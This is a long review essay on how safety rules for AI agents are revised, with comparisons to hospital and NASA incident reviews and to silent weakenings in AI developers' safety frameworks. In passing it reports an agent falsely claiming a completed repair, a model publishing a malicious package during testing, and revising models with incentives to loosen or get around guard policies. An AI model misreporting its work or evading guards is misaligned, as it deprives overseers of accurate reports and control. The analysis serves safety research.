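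AutoSpec loosens rules by design. Adding an exception makes a rule block less, although the paper calls this "tightening" because the rule's condition becomes narrower. The score doesn't count finished tasks directly, but it rises when a revision unblocks harmless sessions. It falls when a revision misses a hazard that the rules used to catch, but unblocking enough harmless sessions can outweigh that loss. Ma and colleagues don't report a separate test of whether the revised rules still catch the hazards that the expert rules caught. In the main test, the revised code rules caught every harmful session, including all those that the expert rules had caught. The revised robot rules missed three harmful sessions, which the expert rules may or may not have caught.

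### An exception that admits a harmful action

Ma and colleagues illustrate their method, AutoSpec, with a rule that blocks all network access. The rule also stops package managers, which download and install software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records contain ten harmful sessions and fifteen harmless ones. The original rule would block all ten harmful sessions and nine of the harmless ones, in which the agent installed software. In one of the harmful sessions, the agent used a package manager to install a program that steals passwords. The exception would let that session through along with the nine harmless ones. This danger is realistic, since Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry during one of Anthropic's tests.

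A more careful reviser might allow only packages on an approved list. If the list lacked packages that two of the harmless sessions needed, the three rules would compare as follows.

| Rule | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all network access | 10 of 10 | 9 of 15 | 0.69 |
| Allow package managers | 9 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 0.95 |
| Allow only approved packages | 10 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 0.91 |

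AutoSpec's score would favour the second rule, which allows a theft that the original rule blocked. A regression test would catch this mistake by replaying every harmful session that the original rule blocked and rejecting the revision if any of them gets through.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) defines a regression as a case that the old rules decided correctly and the new ones get wrong. Its system can delete and rewrite rules, and it counts regressions by replaying past cases. But it weighs them against the failures that an edit fixes, so it could still accept the bad exception. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) is stricter and does not let gains elsewhere make up for a marked decline in any earlier case. It measures task performance, so anyone using it to protect safety rules would have to add measures of harm.

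Replay also works only if the records include a malicious installation. If they don't, a reviewer can examine the actions that the old rule blocks and the new one allows, in this case all network access by package managers. The reviewer can then try harmful examples, such as a package with a misspelt name or a command that uploads a private file. Logical and mutation tests make this search more systematic.

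### Replacing the whole specification

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes EPO-Safe, a system that gives the reviser much less information. A monitor flags each dangerous action with a single bit and gives no reason. After a few attempts at a task, a language model receives its current instructions, its plans, the rewards it earned and any warnings. It then writes a new set of at most ten rules, which replaces the old set completely.

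In one grid game, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. Pushing it down into a corner is irreversible and earns a visible score of 45 but a hidden safety score of 35. A detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both. After one round, the model wrote that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe.

Gallego tested EPO-Safe with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five grid games and five text scenarios, such as migrating a database. Gallego compared it with fixed instructions, fixed instructions to reason step by step, and revision based on reward alone. In the last of three rounds, EPO-Safe with Claude had a median of zero warnings in all five games, and both models had none in the text scenarios. However, one Gemini run ended a boat-racing game with 26 warnings.

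In that game, Claude began with a safe route and a hidden score of 20. After two revisions aimed only at increasing reward, it was going round the course the wrong way and its hidden score was −10. The test may exaggerate the effect, because the prompt for this baseline stated that there had been no safety warnings even when the agent had acted dangerously.

EPO-Safe can delete any rule. Its formal goal is the highest reward that triggers no warnings, but only the prompt and the next round's warnings enforce this. Nothing checks a new specification before the agent uses it. In the box game, the third version no longer specified the dangerous direction. It only advised approaching hazards from a safe side, without specifying which side was safe. Each round repeats the same game, so the agent faced the old danger again after the first two revisions. But the model wrote the third version after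 the last round, so Gallego did not test whether an agent following it would still avoid the hazard.

When a rule works and the agent avoids the box, the warnings stop, so later rounds contain no evidence for keeping the rule. Missed warnings could make this worse. Gallego suspects they would do more harm than false warnings, but tested only false ones. When half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, the hidden score fell by 15 percent on average and by 59 percent in the worst game.

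### Revising prompts, permissions and guard policies together

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revises five kinds of text at once: the agent's safety prompt, lessons from past tasks, step-by-step procedures, permissions, and a policy on how to interpret verdicts from the guard, a separate model that judges whether actions are safe. After each task, a revising model receives the record of what happened, the current texts, the history of edits, and the benchmark's result on whether the outcome was safe and the task complete. An unfinished task counts as a failure, just as an unsafe outcome does.

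In one task, a user reported power cuts in the north of a city. The agent noted that it was unsure which grid the user meant, tried to send a repair team to one anyway, and reported success although the system showed that no team had gone. The revising model added two lessons telling the agent to resolve such doubts before acting on critical infrastructure and to report what the system shows. It did not change the other four kinds of text.

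The main test was a sequence of 1,024 tasks, and the agent saw each one once. Halfway through, Cheng and colleagues also retrained the guard on its past judgements, penalizing it more for approving a harmful action than for a false alarm. They then froze the system and tested it on 300 new tasks, including 200 in which an attacker tried to mislead the agent. Their strongest baseline was *SHE* (2026), which revises four kinds of text.

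| System | Unsafe outcomes, main test | Tasks completed, main test | Unsafe outcomes, new tasks with attacks | Unsafe outcomes, new ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without safeguards | 74.7% | 22.7% | 89.5% | 45.0% |
| SHE | 24.1% | 63.9% | 29.0% | 29.6% |
| SafeCoEvo before any revision | 28.4% | 43.8% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| SafeCoEvo after revision | 14.0% | 76.1% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Revision made the agent much safer against attackers, but on ordinary new tasks it made the agent less safe and cut the share of tasks completed from 73 percent to 68. The decline in safety was about six tasks in a hundred, so it may be partly chance, but the overall rate of 7.7 percent on new tasks does not show it. A second round of guard training brought unsafe outcomes back down to 17 percent.

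The revising model can replace the whole safety prompt and overwrite the guard policy. Unfinished tasks count against it, which creates an incentive to loosen both. Its instructions forbid lessons that teach the agent to get around the guard, but the model may not follow them. The only automatic check before an edit takes effect examines the edit's structure and does not replay earlier tasks. Cheng and colleagues compare overall rates before and after revision, which cannot show whether a particular edit undid an earlier protection.

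*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) found that guardrail tools that rewrite themselves systematically introduce vulnerabilities, and recommends continuous verification. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure, closer to change control in engineering. A failure starts an investigation but never changes the active rules automatically, and a proposed change must pass tests on examples not used to draft it.

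### Blocking a repeat and repairing the agent

When AIR blocks a second attempt to copy the list of user accounts, the agent has still planned to copy it. The rule prevents that action but doesn't change the agent's tendency to plan such actions, which may lead to a harmful action that no rule describes. AutoSpec's rules have the same limitation. EPO-Safe and SafeCoEvo change the instructions that the agent reads, so the agent may make a safer plan if it follows them.

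A block that reliably prevents harm can count as a repair of the whole system, as the limits on MCAS did for the 737 MAX. The agent itself is repaired only if it behaves safely without the block. None of the four systems retrains the model that acts, so deleting the revised text would bring back the original agent with all its faults. A careless deletion is therefore dangerous even after months without an incident.

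One way to test whether an agent still needs a rule is to remove the rule and repeat the task in an isolated copy of the system. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports such tests for five past failures of coding agents in a personal repository. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks. In three of those, the failure did not return even without its fix. In the fourth, the agent again left an outdated count in the documentation unless an automatic check stopped it. With an older model, a written rule about estimating task length did not correct the agent's overestimates, so adding an instruction does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

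Some rules become unnecessary as models improve, and a test like this is a better reason to delete a rule than wanting the agent to finish more tasks. But Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran each condition only three times. An agent that deletes the wrong files once in a hundred tasks would pass all three runs about 97 percent of the time.

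## How often incident reviews repair the fault

The shuttle, San Onofre and 737 MAX cases led to long inquiries because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how ordinary reviews end. Researchers have counted what ordinary reviews recommend or change, mostly in hospitals and in one study at NASA. In the hospital studies, fewer than one in ten recommendations call for the kind of change thought most likely to last, such as a redesign. NASA's engineers did better, changing software after about 45 percent of the most serious anomalies on seven spacecraft.

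### The action hierarchy

Most of the hospital studies grade fixes with the action hierarchy, a ranking from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Fixes rank higher the less they depend on people remembering to do the right thing.

| Level | Typical fixes |
|---|---|
| Strong | Altering a building, standardising equipment, simplifying a process, adding a forcing function |
| Medium | Improving software, adding a checklist, increasing staff, revising an existing policy |
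| Weak | Training, warnings, double checks, writing a new policy |

A forcing function is a design that makes the wrong action impossible, such as a connector that fits only the correct tube. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* lists an instruction to check patients' drips every two hours as an example of a weaker measure.

For the pump with the slow pressure sensor, a faster sensor would count as strong and an order for an operator to stop the pump would count as weak. A strong fix is more likely to repair the underlying fault, but it may not, because the hierarchy grades only the kind of fix. NASA's vent holes in the shuttle tank's foam were a physical change, yet the foam kept coming off because engineers had partly misunderstood the cause.

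### What hospitals recommend

After a serious incident, hospitals usually carry out a root cause analysis, in which a small team traces the causes and recommends changes. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined all 302 analyses that one large teaching hospital in New York State conducted between 2001 and 2008. The teams proposed solutions in only 106 of them. They proposed nothing when they decided that care had met the standard and no action was needed.

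The researchers read the 499 solutions and sorted them by type. Training made up 20 percent, changes to a work process another 20 percent, and reminders of existing policy 15 percent. Changes to the physical environment or to computer systems together made up 9 percent.

In one case, surgical staff had left a sponge inside a patient. The review team concluded that the hospital's policy on counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed to re-emphasise it at staff meetings. The requirement stayed as strict as before, but the proposal changed nothing in the operating room to make a miscount less likely. Staff kept leaving objects inside patients, and the hospital reviewed 25 such cases during the eight years. Kellogg and colleagues attribute the recurrences to weak solutions. That is plausible, but they had no comparison hospital with stronger solutions, and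 they accept that some kinds of incident can't be eliminated.

Larger studies have since applied the hierarchy directly. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, had an expert grade every recommendation from 227 analyses in Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, sampled 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states in 2022 and 2023. They gave some recommendations more than one grade because each combined several actions. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, pooled recommendations from published studies in six countries.

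England has an independent national body that investigates patient safety and makes recommendations to other national organisations. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 of the body's recommendations from 2021 and 2022.

| Study | Grades given | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
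| Lea and colleagues | 3,262 | 7% | 28% | 65% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Peerally and colleagues | 39 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The pooled figures include the Victorian ones, so the four results are not independent. The pooled row also leaves out 1,317 recommendations that did not fit the hierarchy, half of them because they were too vague to classify. The English row may be a little unfair to the investigators, because a national policy could in principle lead to stronger action in local hospitals.

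The strong column is more informative than the other two because the line between medium and weak is partly arbitrary. Under the hierarchy, writing a new policy is weak but improving an existing one is medium. Revising policies and guidelines was the most common type of recommendation in the 2022–23 Australian sample, so much of that sample's medium share is changes to documents.

The share of recommendations that are strong also understates how often a review proposes a substantial change, because a review may recommend one redesign along with four reminders. In Victoria, 62 of the 227 analyses, or 27 percent, contained at least one strong recommendation. In the later Australian sample, the figure was 20 percent. These are the closest available estimates of how often a hospital review recommends a lasting repair, but neither shows whether the hospital made it.

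### What engineers changed on seven spacecraft

Engineers can't replace a part on a probe near Saturn, but they can send it new software. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) studied 199 critical anomalies on seven spacecraft that NASA launched between 1989 and 1999. They classified each report separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. An anomaly was any behaviour that surprised the operators, including near misses and false alarms.

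The most common response to a spacecraft anomaly, in 61 cases (31 percent), was to change a procedure or a document. Engineers changed software on the ground in 45 cases and software on the spacecraft in 44. Nobody fixed anything in 27 cases. In five of those, the mission was lost before a fix was possible, and eight were correct behaviour that an operator had not expected.

The figures may understate the number of repairs. After one anomaly, engineers first restricted operations to prevent the situation from recurring, then added software that could detect and handle it. When an anomaly had several fixes, the researchers needed a rule for which one to count, and the example they gave was to count the first. In this case, that rule would count the temporary restriction and miss the later repair.

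A companion paper, Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (2003), is unusual in recording what happened to the requirements. It examined 189 critical anomalies on the same seven spacecraft. Of the 44 that led to changes in onboard software, 11 produced a new requirement. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, such as debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft's navigation. The other four required software to compensate for hardware, for instance by correcting for an antenna's interference with sensor readings.

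All 11 added something for the software to do, so none was a narrowing. The researchers comment that "what broke was not always what got fixed", since software often made up for failed hardware. Making up for a failure in this way can still count as a repair. They also checked whether staff on the ground had been quietly working around faults in the spacecraft's software, and found only six cases in which a problem in that software led to a fix elsewhere.

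The spacecraft figures are not directly comparable with the hospital ones, because they count completed changes, while the hospital studies mostly count recommendations. The gap is still large enough to suggest that an organisation's control over its own technology matters. The spacecraft teams could rewrite their software, but a hospital team usually cannot redesign a bought-in device.

### Why reviews settle for weaker fixes

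One reason is that investigators find the kinds of causes their method has them look for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals and argued that every manual contains a model of how accidents happen. If the model is a chain of individual actions, investigators will tend to find an individual who acted wrongly, and training that person seems the natural remedy. In 32 of the 300 Australian investigations from 2022 and 2023, investigators attributed the incident only to the people involved, although in almost all of the 300 they claimed to look at the whole system.

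Better investigation methods may not be enough to produce stronger fixes. England's health service has been replacing root cause analysis with an approach that examines how staff, tasks, equipment and organisation interact. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind at one mental health organisation. The new reports involved families more and focused more on the organisation, but their solutions were not clearly better. Administrative controls, such as training and policy changes, made up 89 percent of them, compared with 82 percent under the old method. That difference means little, because the samples were very small and the new reports all concerned deaths by suicide, homicide or similar causes.

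In a second study, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel looked at the step from causes to remedies. In practice, the remedy depends on its cost, whether the people affected will cooperate and what the investigator knows, as well as the causes found. Investigators may therefore concentrate on causes they think they can do something about.

England's national investigators cannot enforce their recommendations, so they consult the organisations that will receive them. In an interview, one investigator told Peerally and colleagues that "the right thing" sometimes could not be done for lack of money or political will. Another reported softening recommendations after recipients called them unachievable. Recipients complained that investigators had not costed their proposals, which is a fair objection if the recipients are expected to pay for them.

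Short deadlines also favour weak fixes. The New York hospital's teams had 30 to 60 days and typically met once or twice, which is enough to schedule a training session but rarely enough to design and test new equipment. Fear of liability may also contribute, though the evidence for this is thinner. A new policy shows a court or regulator that the organisation responded, while a redesign could look like an admission that the old design was unsafe.

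Some reviews stop too early. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, describe a Hong Kong hospital's review after a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic. The review attributed the error to unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist, but did not explain what had been unclear. It recommended telling staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

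The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz had made the general complaint decades earlier. In books such as *An Engineer's View of Human Error*, he argued that people will always make occasional slips, so engineers should change the design where they can instead of telling operators to take more care. He wrote that blaming an accident on human error, like blaming a fall on gravity, is accurate but does not help prevent the next one. If an operator opens the wrong one of two identical valves, for example, a manager can issue a reminder to read the labels, or fit a lock that keeps the valve shut while the pipe is under pressure. Kletz accepted that redesign is not always practicable, especially in an existing plant.

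### When a procedure is the right fix

Procedures have the advantage that staff can start following them the same day. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, describes training and policy changes in its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* as often necessary but unlikely to be sufficient on their own. The spacecraft team used a procedure as an interim measure, restricting operations until its new software was ready. But an interim measure can become the only protection for months, as the pilot procedure for the 737 MAX did.

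Writing a new procedure is a real repair when the fault was a missing or incomplete one. In 41 of the spacecraft anomalies, the correction was a new or updated procedure, and Lutz and Mikulski concluded that incomplete procedures had often contributed to the problem. Redesign can also introduce faults. Two of the 44 changes to spacecraft software corrected mistakes in earlier patches.

The hierarchy also gives very different measures the same rank. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of risk controls in health care, notes that "training" can mean anything from a lecture to an immersive group simulation. The study also found mostly weak fixes when clinical teams looked for hazards before anyone had been harmed, so the pattern is not limited to reviews done under pressure after an accident. Its researchers question whether a ranking borrowed from other industries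 suits medicine at all. In mental health care, for instance, the hazard may be a patient's changing intentions, which equipment cannot fully control, although a door alarm can still remove one means of suicide.

Lea and colleagues found little direct evidence that strong actions work better than weak ones in hospitals. The best argument that they do is that a forcing function, unlike a reminder, keeps working when staff are tired or new. That is a good reason to prefer redesign, but a weak recommendation doesn't prove that the fault remained.

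### What nobody has counted

Few of these studies tracked the results of recommendations. None of the 11 in the pooled review reported comprehensively whether similar incidents happened again. In one of them, local managers judged that 84 percent of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better, and none of the managers reported that an action had made things worse. Managers have an interest in favorable ratings, but counting later incidents would not show conclusively whether the actions worked either, because hospital reporting systems catch only a minority of incidents.

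The hospital studies also do not record whether a revised policy promised less than the old one. The pooled review contains 306 recommendations to adjust or improve a policy or guideline, and that heading could cover both adding a check and dropping one that staff had failed to perform. The spacecraft study of requirements comes closest to recording this difference, but it covers only onboard software. A new operating restriction in a ground procedure could have reduced what a spacecraft was expected to do without appearing among the study's 11 new requirements.

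These counts do not cover AI incidents, and the hospital percentages should not be applied to AI developers. A developer that controls its own software is in some ways more like a spacecraft team than a hospital. OpenAI's Control Room and Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts resemble strong actions, whereas Anthropic's new checks by outside testers depend on people remembering to do them. But two prominent breaches cannot establish a rate. That would require a list of incidents that the developers did not select themselves, the old and new rules for each, and a later test of whether the fault remained.

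## Comparing published versions with what their authors say changed

Zhu compared successive versions of AI developers' frontier safety frameworks to count how often a revision promises less, which the hospital studies did not count. Zhu also checked every change against the developer's published statement of what it changed. For 64 percent of the changes that mattered, a reader of that statement would not learn which commitment had changed and in which direction.

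### Tracing a revision

The first step is to collect every published version, including those the developer has since taken down. Zhu searched the developers' sites and the Internet Archive's copies of old web pages, and gathered 43 framework files from twelve developers. Zhu also stored a hash of each file, a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters it. Other researchers can use the hash to confirm that they have the same document. Comparing hashes also revealed nine files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. Most of these edits were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname, but two changes to Meta's framework in early 2025 were not.

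The next step is to list the commitments in the older version. A commitment is any statement in which the developer undertakes to do something, whether it "must" do it or only "may". A plain description of practice, such as "we test every model", counts as a firm promise. The researcher then looks for the passage on the same subject in the newer version, even if the developer has moved or reworded it, and gives the commitment one of these codes:

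- retained;
- strengthened;
- weakened, which includes commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another;
- removed;
- relocated to a companion document or a recommendation;
- added, if the older version had nothing like it.

A change is material if it alters at least one of six things. The examples below come from Zhu's collection, except the one on disclosure, which is invented.

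| What changed | Older text | Newer text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Meta's framework covers models that match or exceed the best existing ones | It covers only models that exceed them |
| Threshold or trigger | xAI accepts a model that is dishonest in less than half of a test | xAI judges whether each risk is acceptable, with no number |
| Actor | Outside experts test xAI's safeguards | No commitment to outside testers |
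| Strength of the duty | Google DeepMind "will" update its safety case | It "may" do so if it considers this necessary |
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its full test results | The developer publishes a summary |
| Consequence | Meta does not release a high-risk model | Meta releases it if safeguards reduce the risk enough |

Zhu ranks the strength of a duty by its verb, from "will" and "commit to" (the strongest) through "aim to" and "may" to "recommend" (the weakest). Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change because the list defines what the commitment covers, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" usually isn't material.

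Finally, the researcher reads the revision account alone and checks whether it shows that this commitment changed, and in which direction. Meta disclosed both in its changelog for its high-risk models, so that change was announced. Microsoft doubled the interval between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve, but described this in its changelog only as "adjusting the update cadence". That change was partly announced, because a reader could tell that the schedule had changed but not whether reviews had become more or less frequent. OpenAI listed twelve items in its change log without mentioning that outside testing had become discretionary, so that change was silent.

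The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number that were silent, then

strict rate = (*P* + *S*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

OpenAI made 42 material changes in its 2025 revision. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is (14 + 10) / 42, or 57 percent. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10 / 42, or 24 percent.

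### How much the accounts left out

Zhu traced twelve revisions by seven developers. Eight of them came with a revision account.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
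| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four revisions were xAI's, and it published no account of any of them.

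A long explanation can still leave out many changes. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping promises that bound it alone, but it described groups of changes instead of listing them. It did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or say what had happened to its plans for security audits. Zhu eventually found a counterpart to the audit plans in the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate Anthropic document, and changed the code from "removed" to "relocated". The framework commits Anthropic to regular tests and independent review of security controls, but not to using well-known outside attackers, as the earlier plan did.

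Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0. A few changed words altered the meaning of one threshold, which concerns models that speed up AI research. The old text covered a model that "can or has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new text covers one that "has been used" to accelerate it substantially "from historical rates".

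Zhu counts this as a weakening because the threshold no longer includes a number. That reason is debatable under Zhu's own rules, since the number followed "e.g." and was only an illustration. DeepMind also dropped the word "can", which is a stronger reason for calling the new text weaker. Read literally, the new text means that a model able to double the pace of research does not reach the threshold until somebody uses it to do so.

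### Which changes went unannounced

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated one. Including the 173 commitments that developers added lowers the share to just under half. The 75 percent figure is a better guide to what happens when a developer changes an existing commitment, but it does not mean that three-quarters of all changes loosen requirements.

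On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Vaughan's structural secrecy can explain why a changelog has gaps, but not why it leaves out weakenings more often than strengthenings. Zhu therefore prefers an explanation from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan and the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson, who described how organisations "decouple" the formal rules they display from the work they do. An organisation that displays its rules to impress outsiders has reason to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu does not claim that anyone hid anything on purpose. People who write changelogs may just be keen on the new measures.

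The difference nearly disappears on the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the developer didn't mention it at all. By that measure, 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings were silent. Developers more often named the subject of a change without admitting its direction when the change was a weakening, as Microsoft did with "adjusting" and DeepMind did with "sharpened". Such vagueness is compatible with decoupling, but the case for decoupling depends on a fine distinction between announced and partly announced changes.

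The sample is also small, with only 54 strengthenings that have an account, and half of the eight revisions contain four or fewer of them. Zhu's significance test for this difference (p = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although changes in one revision share authors and a changelog. The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, which is more persuasive than the test, but in one of those seven the gap is only two percentage points.

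### How reliable the counts are

A Claude model coded 710 commitments in the first round, and other runs and versions of Claude checked its work. All the automated coders came from Anthropic, one of the developers under study. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the texts independently.

The coders agreed closely on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on what a developer had announced. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two Claude models recoded a sample, and their codes for what was announced scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

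Most of the disagreement was over the line between announced and partly announced, but the line between partly announced and silent also moved earlier in the work. After Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67 to 64 percent and the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. The strict rate is safer to quote because it barely changed.

Both rates also depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. If each section of a framework counts as one unit, and one announced change makes the whole section count as announced, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Nobody has calculated the rate for aviation manuals or nuclear licences, so we cannot say whether AI developers are unusually bad at describing their revisions.

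### xAI and Google DeepMind

Human readers had already noticed some of the same changes. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI were still working on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the frameworks, so the researchers could compare the scores before and after.

In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify". These changes lowered xAI's scores for outside checks and for its response to emergencies.

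DeepMind's version 2.0 listed what it would monitor after releasing a model, including attempts at misuse and the results of further tests. Version 3.0 referred only to "post-market monitoring". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to find out who made a decision. DeepMind also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done.

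Stelling and colleagues caution that a developer may simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practices, and that some original commitments may have been poorly designed. Without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell these cases from a retreat on safety.

One of xAI's commitments can be judged by the company's conduct as well as by its wording. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do.

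The limit was still in xAI's framework in December 2025. Zhu found that in June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, without publishing an account of the change. The ten months between the breach and the removal make it hard to say whether one led to the other. But if xAI now released another model as dishonest as Grok Code Fast 1, the framework would have no numerical limit on dishonesty for it to exceed.

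xAI has been more open about Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before a conversation. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt and started publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site that records every change to a file. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, xAI deleted a published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Anyone could see which line had gone and when. However, xAI later blamed the posts on outdated code elsewhere in its system, which the published prompt did not reveal. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI has released only some of its prompts, and a public file does not prove that the live chatbot is using the same text.

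### People and programs that watch for changes

Zhu's method is slow, and several organisations look for changes as they happen. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that disputed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, runs a tracker called Watchtower. It logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and its staff investigate whether companies followed their published rules. Watchtower does not calculate how much change goes unannounced or test whether two people would classify an edit the same way, but it allows people to question a company while the decision is still recent.

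Automated services cover far more pages but can't always distinguish important changes from trivial ones. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks policies across 59 AI platforms. In July 2026 it detected a change to OpenAI's page about its Frontier Governance Framework, the companion document on the company's legal duties. A title line had disappeared from the page and the word "Loading…" had appeared, which ConductAtlas (2026) recorded as two modified sentences. The service rated the change as low in severity and described it as formatting, but its summary began "OpenAI updated its Frontier Governance Framework", and a reader who saw only those words could think that OpenAI had revised its commitments.

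The opposite error, missing a real change, is more serious. ConductAtlas compared versions of a short announcement that linked to the framework. If OpenAI replaced the framework and left the announcement alone, that comparison would show no change. A monitor therefore has to download and hash the framework itself. Someone then has to read any differences to judge whether they matter, because a corrected surname changes the hash just as Meta's deletion of "match or" does.

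The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, relies on expert judgement instead. For its Summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Their conclusion broadly agrees with the textual evidence, but they are not neutral judges of how much the changes matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

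Grades are also a poor way to detect a weaker revision, because a framework can become weaker and still be better than its rivals. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, the highest mark of any company, although one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers chose their own weights for the evidence, so the grade does not show how much Anthropic was marked down for dropping its commitment to pause.

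### What the law requires

California and the European Union both regulate how developers revise their frameworks. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a published justification for any "material modification", but it does not define the phrase or require a review after an incident. Each developer must describe in its own framework what would trigger an update.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more demanding, although signing it is voluntary. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why" the framework changed. Signatories must reassess their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for example because a serious incident or near miss suggests an unacceptable risk. The incident can involve "similar models", so a breach at one company may oblige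 another to reassess. The assessment must also list any times the company failed to follow its framework and explain why.

Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days, so the office could repeat Zhu's analysis for every signatory, including any whose documents outsiders cannot read. The public may see much less because, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks only when this is needed to reduce risks.

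Neither set of rules requires a developer to list each change individually. A company could satisfy California's rules with a good explanation of why it revised its framework, and the EU's with a changelog that describes changes only in groups. Zhu traced three revisions made before California's law took effect in January 2026, which had a combined strict rate of 60 percent, and five made since, which had a rate of 67 percent. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but there is no sign of an improvement.

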